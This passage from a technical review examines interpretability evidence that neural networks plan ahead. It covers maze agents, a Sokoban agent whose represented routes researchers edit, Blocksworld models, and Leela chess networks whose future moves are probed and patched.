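But Stan's failures are weak evidence about removal. Those tests used mazes with an extra connection for the edit to remove, and the added text made the prompts longer than Stan could handle even without an edit. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. Another possible reason is that the prompt lists connections but not walls, so an added connection contradicts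 nothing in the prompt, while a removed one is still listed in earlier tokens that later layers can read.

The additions show that these networks use an internal map to choose their paths, but not that the route exists inside the network before it writes the first step. The edit comes right after the first layer, so the network could still work out each step from the altered map when it reaches that step. Spies and colleagues noticed features that seemed to be part of a representation of the path, but set them aside to isolate the connections.

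*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports a related experiment on a language model that infers a graph's structure from its prompt. Copying the last token's activations from a prompt about one graph into a run on another made the model favor neighbors in the first graph. By the late layers, this held even for connections absent from the second prompt. The paper takes this as evidence that the model represents the whole graph. But those connections may well have appeared in the first prompt, and activations copied from a late layer can already contain the model's next choice. Steering with one general direction, which carries less information, worked much less well for such connections.

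Changing the goal can also redirect a network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the agent sometimes heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network mark where the cheese is.

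Setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels that track the cheese, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, to a high value often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. Distant squares were harder targets. Averaged over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Even at 0.7 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

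A control supports the view that the channels carry the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze, then checked the agent's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

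Their other edits suggest that the asymmetry in Spies and colleagues' mazes is not general. Subtracting a vector that represents the presence of cheese made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, while adding the vector had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when it was added.

None of this requires the agent to represent a route. A network that encodes where the walls and the marker are could choose one move at a time, processing the maze again before each one, and moving the marker would still redirect it. Bush and colleagues instead edit their Sokoban agent's represented route and leave the goal and the walls unchanged.

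### Future steps in Blocksworld

Language models have been tested on a similar puzzle called Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of colored blocks by moving one block at a time. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on plans of up to six steps. On the hardest puzzles, the models got the whole plan right 61% and 63% of the time. At the first step, a probe could predict the color that one of the models would choose at the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, well above the 0.17 expected from guessing evenly among the six colors. But this was the best result among many probes, each tested on only about 80 cases, and some of the accuracy may come from colors that are predictable from the puzzle itself.

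Men and colleagues also hid the colors in all the steps the model had already written, then revealed those in one step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Revealing the second step raised this probability by 0.24 for the sixth step. They regard this as causal proof of look-ahead, since an earlier decision helps with a later one. But revealing an earlier step would also help a model with no plan, because where the blocks are now depends on which ones have moved.

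A more direct test would change the color that the probe reads for step six and check whether the model later picks the block of the new color. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses the same sequence, probing and then intervening, on networks that solve routing problems.

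## Can a Sokoban agent be made to follow a different plan?

In the maze experiments, researchers redirected networks by changing their map or goal. In Sokoban, researchers have edited the route itself by writing different moves into the network's activations, then checked whether the agent made them.

### The game and the agent

On each turn, the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. If a box is on that square, the agent pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. Because the agent can't pull, it can never get a box out of a corner, and it can usually only slide a box that is against a wall along that wall. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off one, and gains 10 for solving the level. It also loses 0.01 points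 per step, and it isn't directly rewarded for planning.

The networks that play Sokoban are small enough to study in detail. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, compares its agent's 1.28 million parameters with the 124 million in GPT-2 small.

The DRC agent makes three passes through its three layers before each move, and each pass is called a tick. At every tick, each layer receives the encoded board, its own state from the previous tick and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer, which has no layer below it, receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. The agent therefore performs nine rounds of computation before it moves.

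A layer updates each square using the 3-by-3 patch of activations around it and a rough summary of the whole board, so detailed information about a route spreads only one square per update. Each layer's activations consist of a cell state, which serves as memory, and a hidden state computed from it. Bush and colleagues edit the cell state, while later work has focused on the hidden state.

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent with this layout would plan square by square. They looked for two pieces of information about each square. The probe described earlier reads the first, the *box push direction*, which is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The second is the *agent approach direction*, which covers whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.

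These describe how the agent enters a square and how a box leaves it, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Probes for how the agent leaves a square and how a box enters it did somewhat worse.

In the second layer, the box probe's F1 score was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The agent probe scored 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer. A probe given only the contents of the square it was classifying identified none of the squares labeled up, down or left. That baseline is weak, but probes given a 3-by-3 patch of the board still scored only 0.33 to 0.42, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for probes given a 3-by-3 patch of the network's activations.

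### Sending the agent the long way

Bush and colleagues tested both kinds of information by editing them. For boxes, they used the levels described earlier, in which one box has a short and a long route to its target. For the agent's own movements, they built levels with all the boxes and targets in one part of the board, which the agent can reach by a short or a long path. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected each one to make eight versions, giving 200 per type.

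In every level, they added "never" vectors along the short route and one direction vector where the long route begins. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to about the same length. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, averaged over five probes of each kind.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
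| Agent route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because these levels offer only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one favors the long one. Some random directions must have worked much better than others, since the standard deviation among the five probes was as high as 38 percentage points. The box result in the first layer is fairly weak evidence, with a success rate of 56% against 32% for random vectors. In the third layer, where the rates are 81% and 4%, disruption alone can't explain the result. For the agent's own route, the gap is at least 60 points in every layer.

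Bush and colleagues also tried the direction vectors without the "never" vectors. The edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for agent routes than for box routes. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own route largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes more by extending the directions it has marked. If so, the high success rates for agent routes partly reflect the network's ability to find another path once an edit has blocked the first, and the box edits come closer to inserting a new plan.

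Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after four moves, with and without the edit, to see whether it had changed along with the behavior. The arrows followed the short route without the edit and the long route with it. The missing arrows on the short route are weak evidence that the plan changed, because the "never" vectors directly lower the probe's scores there. The new arrows are stronger evidence because most of them are on squares that nobody edited. The network itself must have extended the plan from the one step that the experimenters wrote. These are selected examples, though, and Bush and colleagues don't report how often the decoded plan changed across all 200 levels.

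The edits in both sets of levels were meant to make the agent play worse, but in another 200 levels they were meant to help it. In each of these levels, one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. When the agent could move immediately, it always made this mistake, but it solved most of the levels when it had to stand still for a few steps first.

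Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan representation to include a step into the corridor, a push moving the nearer box out of the way, or both. With a suitable layer and strength, these edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise lost. An edit might also help just by delaying the fatal push and so giving the network more time, but the random vectors control for this. In the second layer, adding the step was highly successful, while adding the push worked no better than random vectors. In the third layer, adding the push was much more effective than adding the step.

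The agent edit in the second layer succeeded, and the agent pushed the box aside even though the edit contained no instruction about the box. The network apparently changed its plan for the box to fit the step the experimenters had written for the agent.

### Changing one step in hard levels

In levels built around a fork, the agent always has a good alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) call these toy levels and ran a stricter test on a standard set of hard levels. Their agent has the same design but was trained for 2 billion steps, about eight times as long. They applied the targeted edit described earlier only to the square where the box or agent stood. Each time, they wrote in a direction other than the one the agent was about to choose.

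The success rates reported earlier, 49.3% for box directions and 7.1% for agent directions, come from about 24,000 such edits. Probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill did about as badly as the agent-direction probe, at 5.5% and 4.6%.

The best-case rates, which allow three attempts, were 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions. A simple calculation shows how much the extra attempts could contribute. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would succeed in

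1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 87%

of cases. For agent directions, the same calculation gives about 20%, almost exactly the reported rate. The best-case rates therefore show that some alternative move is usually available through the box probe, but they are not evidence that the failed edits were mostly bad moves.

The 7.1% for agent directions seems to conflict with the 90 to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Bush and colleagues edited how the agent enters a square and also suppressed the whole competing route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited how the agent leaves a square, and changed only one square.

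The most important difference may be that the agent in Bush and colleagues' levels is walking freely when it reaches the fork. In ordinary play, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and the box's route then determines where it has to go. In simple levels of their own, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network seems to prioritize its box plan and use the agent's directions as secondary guidance. In one level, the agent could take either of two equally good paths. Without intervention, it went three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the experimenters wrote one of the paths into its agent directions on the first step, it followed that path without turning back. The agent's planned movements affect its behavior when the box plan leaves the choice open, and the 7.1% average includes many situations in which it does not.

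### Resistance and replanning

The box edits also tended to fail when they required a push that would trap a box, for example against a wall when its target was somewhere else.

One explanation is that the network computes where the push would lead and rejects it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that the edit was incomplete. It changed the plan on the box's square, but the activations on the surrounding squares still contained the old route, and these feed into the box's square at every tick. If they are right, rewriting the whole route consistently, including the steps after the bad push, should weaken the resistance. They don't report that test, so we can't yet tell from the refusals whether the network evaluates its moves.

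In one almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to impose a detour for four moves, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing on the fifth move, the agent left the detour and took a shorter path to the target.

We should expect an edit to wear off if the network keeps revising its plan from the current board. The board shows where the box and target are, but not the experimenters' detour. The agent will take the better route unless the network's memory of the detour outweighs what it computes from the board. In the level with two equally good paths, the board favors neither, which may be why a single edit was enough to settle the choice. An edit that wears off can still show that the plan controls the next move, but not that the agent would stick to a bad plan.

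### Reading the plan from single channels

A probe combines many activations, some of which the network may not use for planning. In their later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the hidden state by hand instead of using probes. They compared the activity of all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, across the board with the agent's later actions.

Most channels have a recognizable role. Twenty mark the squares from which a box will move in one direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

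To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear formula. When the formula included the future movements of the boxes and the agent, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box channels and 0.51 with the agent channels. When it included only the objects currently on the board, the correlations were below 0.2.

The network has several channels for the same direction partly because it plans over different time spans. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it, a single arrow can't represent both moves. The network marks the later push in a long-term "down" channel, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active only after the first box has gone. The plan therefore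 contains some information about order, although it is organized mainly by location.

The memory ablation described earlier shows that the network relies on these stored plans. Ablating the path channels' memory reduced the number of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. The 10.5% drop suggests that some useful memory lies outside the path channels, or that some labels are wrong.

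Taufeeque and colleagues also wrote different moves into the channels to test whether they determine which way the agent goes, which ablation can't show. Across 10,000 moments from ordinary play, they measured how often the agent switched to the action the edit specified. The table compares the results with the best-case rates from their earlier probes.

| Edited activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
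| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The order of the channel groups fits how the network turns a plan into a move. Suppose it plans to push a box down. The agent must stand on the square above and move down, so an agent "down" channel copies the box "down" channel, shifted up by one square. Four next-action channels then pick out the direction marked on the agent's current square. Four more spread this direction across the whole board, where the output network reads it. Edits near the end of this chain work almost every time because little computation remains to undo them. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent path channels score lower because they affect the move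 only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations.

These rates measure only the agent's next action. They show that the channels are labeled correctly and that the network acts on the current step of its plan, but not that changing the tenth step would change the tenth move. Bush and colleagues' routes are better evidence about longer stretches of behavior, because the agent had to follow the long route to the end.

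Taufeeque and colleagues argue that channels steer the agent better than probes because a probe is trained to predict the plan, and any activation that correlates with the plan can improve its predictions. Their probes gave weight to the path channels but also to channels that merely correlated with the plan. An edit along the probe's direction therefore partly changes activations that don't influence the agent.

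The earlier numerical example shows how large this loss can be. The probe's weights were (3, 4), and the edit raised the score by 19 by changing the activations from (1, 2) to (3.28, 5.04). The second activation contributed 3.04 × 4 = 12.16 of those 19 points. If only the first activation affects behavior, 64% of the increase in the score has no effect on what the agent does. The probe's score would indicate a complete change of plan, but the first activation would have moved by only 2.28. It would have to move by 6.33 to produce the same score on its own.

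This explanation is plausible, but the agent results support it more strongly than the box results. Agent channels clearly outperform the agent probe, at 53% against 21%. For boxes, the difference is small, at 86.3% against 82.5%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The two studies may also have used levels of different difficulty. A direct test would remove the suspect channels from the probe's weights and check whether its edits then worked as well as the channel edits.

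### How the network extends a path

In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the experimenters wrote one step of the long route and the network supplied the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis of their own agent's weights suggests how it could do this. The network appears to build a path in four steps:

1. The weights that process the board activate path channels on a few squares next to boxes and targets.
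2. *Plan extension kernels* lengthen these fragments one square at a time. If a box will go right from square 3, it will land on square 4, so a forward kernel activates "right" on square 4. Backward kernels work from the target. To reach square 8 by a push to the right, a box must come from square 7, and before that from square 6.
3. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channels to another's, which adds turns. Their weights are smaller, so a path goes straight on unless something stops it.
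4. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path from running through them and can also prune a path that has reached a dead end.

For a single row of the board, we can write a simplified version of the update. Let R(x) be the activation for "right" on square x. Then

R_new(x) = a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) + e(x)

Here a is the weight of the forward kernel, b is the weight of the backward kernel, and e(x) is the contribution from the board, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The real network uses several channels for each direction and passes these sums through nonlinear gates, so the formula describes only the basic pattern.

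The kernels effectively encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game that nobody built into the network. Most of the evidence for this comes from inspecting the weights and watching activations spread, but Taufeeque and colleagues also tested it by strengthening the weights.

The researchers tested the network on boards larger than any it had trained on. Its output stage accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so they replaced it with a small probe for the next action, which chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time. With this change, the network solved a winding level on a 20-by-20 board but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions. It also solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, but no larger ones. On the 40-by-40 board, the plan faded after about 10 to 15 squares.

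The remedy described earlier, multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, is called *weight steering*. It let the network solve the 40-by-40 level, and a factor of 1.2 increased the size of the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

Such a small change can have a large effect because it compounds with every square. Suppose that each extension keeps 80% of the previous square's activation (a made-up figure). After 20 squares, only 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96%, which leaves 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% after 20 squares. A slightly larger change can fail because multiplying the weights by 1.4 raises the share to 112%, so activation grows with every square until the nonlinear gates limit it. Such growth would fit the loop and the chaotic activations that Taufeeque and colleagues saw at 1.4.

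Unlike a direction vector, a constant factor contains no information about the solution, so the route that the agent followed on the large board must have come from the network's own computation. This is good evidence that the agent had failed before because its plan faded. The experiment is weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, because Taufeeque and colleagues scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state and report that scaling only those of the path channels did not work as well.

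### Other networks

Four more DRC agents, trained from different random starting weights, developed much the same structure. Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the agents' channels automatically, by how well each one predicted later moves. They found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each network, along with similar extension kernels. On the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones (an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100). They report no edits to the other four networks, so the evidence that they depend on their path channels is indirect.

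Plans also appear in networks with other designs. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC with one layer and one tick. A probe read its box plan with an F1 score of 72.3, mostly for moves in the near future. They also examined a ResNet, which processes the board through a fixed series of layers and keeps no memory between moves, so it has to compute its plan again at every move. Its box plan was still almost as easy to read as the full DRC's, with a score of 84.5. They report no results from editing the plan in either network.

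Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because it has a set of activations for every square and a push affects only neighboring squares. If a network represented its plans less locally, experimenters would have no obvious square to edit.

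## Does a chess network depend on the future moves it represents?

Chess is less local than Sokoban because a piece can cross the whole board in one move, and an opponent moves too. But Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network stores important information about a future move on the square where the piece will land, so they could edit specific squares.

### A chess engine without its search

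The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. The full engine uses the network to guide a search program that explores possible continuations before picking a move. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Without search, a slightly smaller version earned ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

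The policy network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Each square's token has 768 activations, and attention can connect any two squares. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

The network processes each position in a single pass. It originally also took several earlier positions as input. The researchers fine-tuned it to play equally well without these, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. Unlike the Sokoban agent, this network can't carry a plan over from one move to the next, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers.

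Leela's training encourages something like look-ahead. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the policy network learns to predict how often a search would visit each move. It has to approximate in one pass what the search finds by exploring. But a large collection of heuristics might also approximate the results of a search, so we can't infer from the training which method the network uses.

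In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, the network would have to find White's only winning move, which puts a knight on g6 (column g, row 6), where a black pawn can take it. The knight gives check, and taking it is Black's only response. The capture moves the pawn off the h column, so White's rook can go from d4 to h4 and give checkmate along that column. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, has three moves: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. A heuristic that only counts pieces would reject the first move because it gives up a knight for nothing.

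### Choosing the puzzles and the corrupted positions

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, so they searched for positions that simple rules would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and used a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters as a filter. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

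- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%, which suggests that the puzzle is hard to solve by simple rules.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. If Leela failed, the researchers would not know which line to look for inside it.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move did not depend on an uncertain second one.

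About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The researchers set the cutoffs by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and did not adjust the cutoffs based on their experimental results.

They also used the weak network to choose the corrupted positions for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but lowered the weak network's log-odds for it by no more than 0.2. They dropped changes that clearly improved the player's position, since these often created another excellent move. From the rest, they picked the change that least affected the weak network's probabilities.

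In the example, the change is on h6, which the rook's attack from h4 has to cross. A piece there would block the checkmate, so White would lose the knight for nothing. To detect this, a network has to connect h6 with a rook that is still on d4. A change that let a second black pawn capture on g6 would be a poor choice, because even a network using a simple rule about attacked squares could respond to it.

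This method can exclude only the cues that the weak network has learned. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and may have learned subtler heuristics that also respond to a piece on h6. The selection therefore makes simple explanations unlikely but doesn't rule out more complicated ones.

### Which squares matter, and when

Jenner and colleagues also patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching had the largest effect on h6, the only square where the two inputs differed. In the middle layers, h4 became important. In the late layers, g6 necessarily had the largest effect, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square.

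Replacing the activations on h4 makes Leela less likely to move its knight to g6, although the knight never goes to h4. That square looks the same in both positions, so its activations can differ only because earlier layers have brought in information from elsewhere on the board.

The same pattern holds across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88. Among the 61 squares other than the two target squares and the corrupted one, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. A reduction of 0.55 lowers the winning move's probability from 50% to about 37%, compared with 13% for a reduction of 1.88.

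This is strong evidence that Leela needs the information on that square to find the winning move. But the edit only damages that information, so it doesn't show whether writing in a different third move would make Leela pick a new first move to match. Bush and colleagues ran that kind of test with routes in Sokoban. The edit also doesn't show what the square's activations contain.

Patching the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse. In the second case, this test would not detect the network's use of the reply even if the network did represent and use it.

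### From the third move back to the first

If Leela uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, some part of the network must carry that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of all 360 attention heads one at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. Its position fits the earlier results, since the third move's square loses its importance at about that layer and the first move's square becomes important.

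In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

This is the weight the researchers set to zero in the ablation described earlier. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so it is surprising that removing one can matter this much. In most puzzles, though, the reduction was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route by which future moves affect the choice.

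Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar flow of information in BT4, a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they replaced the network's MLPs with transcoders and its attention layers with a comparable set of sparse features. In a puzzle with the same two moves, knight to g6 and rook to h4, features for a rook attack became active on h4, and later features carried this information to g6. This is only one example, but it comes from a different network and a method that doesn't assume in advance which squares matter.

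### Reading the third move

To find out whether the network represents the third move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modeled on the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe starts from the first move's target square, g6 in the example, and gives every square y on the board a score. Leaving out a constant that is the same for all squares, the score is

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

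Here h_y and h_g6 are the activations on the two squares, and training sets the matrices U and V, which reduce each square's 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe picks the square with the highest score. It is called *bilinear* because it multiplies activations from two squares together. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will come from.

After layer 12, the probe identified the third move's target square in 92% of test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe can't be working out the answer from the position alone. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play, because the researchers removed all others.

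The edits show that Leela depends on the activations on h4, and the probe can identify the rook's move from the activations on h4 and g6 together. These results support each other, but the edit replaced all of the activations on h4, not just the part that the probe reads, so other information on that square might be responsible for the effect.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated these tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output, with similar results. Probe accuracy reached up to 79% on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones, and removing the same weight in L12H12 again caused a drop of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

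### The special role of sacrifices

In the example, the first two moves land on the same square, because the pawn takes the knight on g6. This happens in 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original ones, probably because the weak network rarely finds sacrifices. When Jenner and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, most effects were much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. The result for L12H12 reversed in that group, where removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the one that connects the third move to the first. The averages for the whole dataset therefore mostly reflect how Leela handles sacrifices.

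Cruz (2025) investigates these differences in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using the same network. Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land, with a new digit for each new square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ.

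L12H12 mattered mainly in 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log-odds by 0.73 on average. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer puzzles without checkmate. Leela seems to have several specialized mechanisms for using future moves, and L12H12 is the one it uses in positions like the knight sacrifice.

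### How far ahead?

Cruz also patched the squares of later moves. The fifth move is the player's third turn, and patching its target square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The size of the effect depended on how the fifth move related to the two moves before it, and a similar pattern held for the third move:

| Last three moves | Third-move example | Fifth-move example | Effect of patching the last square |
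|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent moves to the square the player just moved to, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player moves to the square the opponent just moved to | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

L12H12 follows much the same pattern. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's. Cruz concludes that the network has learned a general mechanism it can apply at different points in a line of play. The results mostly support this, with some exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head carries information from the third move's square, while the pattern predicts the fifth's.

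The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz found small patching effects across about 2,200 suitable puzzles, and a probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz describes this as near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Solving a long puzzle doesn't prove that a network represents the whole line. Lin and colleagues report that BT4, without search, solved 99.6% of puzzles with checkmate in one and 70.7% of those with checkmate in five. Checkmate in five takes nine moves, counting both players' moves, but a network might recognize a promising attack and choose the right move each time without representing the ninth move at the start.

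Cruz could also read the opponent's moves from the network with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect either. This is another case where a probe can find information that no edit has yet shown the network to use.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines a related network, Maia, which has eight layers and an adjustable skill level. At higher skill levels, the attention heads with the most influence on knight forks tend to lie in deeper layers. But playing forks may not require look-ahead, so this result doesn't show that stronger play involves looking further ahead.

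### More than one line of play

Jenner and colleagues' experiments all follow a single line of play, so they can't show whether Leela considers alternatives. Cruz tested this with puzzles in which Leela divides its probability between two first moves. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in its line at least 70%. The main line could not end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified.

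In puzzles with two main lines, A and B, Cruz patched one square at a time, using corrupted positions that made both first moves less attractive. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between the lines. Each pattern of squares had only 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects were weaker than in puzzles with one main line.

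These results suggest that Leela represents future moves in two lines at once and that each future move supports the first move of its own line. They are much weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If an edit lowers only B's logit by 1, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%, even though the network's calculation for A has not changed. To find out whether B's future moves affect how Leela evaluates A, one would have to check whether A's logit changes.

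Lin and colleagues found that BT4 also processes its candidate moves largely separately. For each position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by an average of 67%, but later features in the other move's set by only 1.8%. Some separation is inevitable, because the network scores each move from that move's start and end squares. Still, the results are consistent with a network that computes its candidate moves in parallel, with the moves interacting mainly at the end, when the network turns their scores into probabilities.

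## Does a network's choice depend on where it predicts a plan will lead?

In Sokoban and chess, editing a network's represented future moves changes the move it makes now. But the edit could have the same effect on a network that stores a route because similar routes worked in training and follows it without predicting the result. Such a network would not meet Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which also requires a network to evaluate its plans. To test for evaluation, experimenters have to interfere with the predicted outcome as well as the moves.

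### Hiding the consequences of a chess move

Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns by hand and found 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They call these *piece movement heads*. These 78 heads, out of 360 in the network, are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers.

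Leela could use these heads to compute what a future move would achieve. In the knight sacrifice described earlier, the third move puts a rook on h4, giving checkmate along the h column. If Leela represents a rook on h4, its rook heads could carry that information to the squares the rook would attack.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues took the heads that match the piece making the third move. In those heads, they set to zero the attention weights that carry information out of the square where the piece would land. They spared the weight leading to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the example, the rook heads could connect h4 with d4 but could not carry information from h4 to the rest of the board. The experiment used only puzzles whose main line continues after the third move, so that some consequences remained to be worked out.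 (The knight sacrifice ends on the third move, so it illustrates the edit but was not part of the test.)

In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Removing the single weight in L12H12 had an effect this large in just over 10% of puzzles. But the new edit removes many more weights (for a rook, 63 in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total), so general damage is a more serious concern.

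As controls, the researchers blocked the same square in heads for other types of piece, and blocked a random square instead of the third move's. Neither had much effect. The loss therefore depends on blocking the right square in heads for the right type of piece, as we would expect if Leela uses these heads to work out what the third move does.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that piece movement heads probably also serve simpler functions. For example, a rook head might carry the information that h4 is empty, which Leela needs to compute which pieces can already reach each other along that column or row. The random-square control only partly answers this objection, because the third move's square is usually where pieces are interacting and a random square often isn't. A stricter control would block a square that the same piece could also reach and that matters just as much in the current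 position.

Leela's estimate of the game's outcome could provide another check. The network uses the same 15 layers to choose moves and to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. If the edit hides a winning continuation, the estimated chance of winning should fall too. Jenner and colleagues don't report this test.

### How the Sokoban agent drops a blocked route

In the Sokoban agent, a predicted outcome can be as simple as whether a route is blocked. The kernels that extend a path carry negative activations as well as positive ones. When a path runs into a wall, the wall's square gets a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it.

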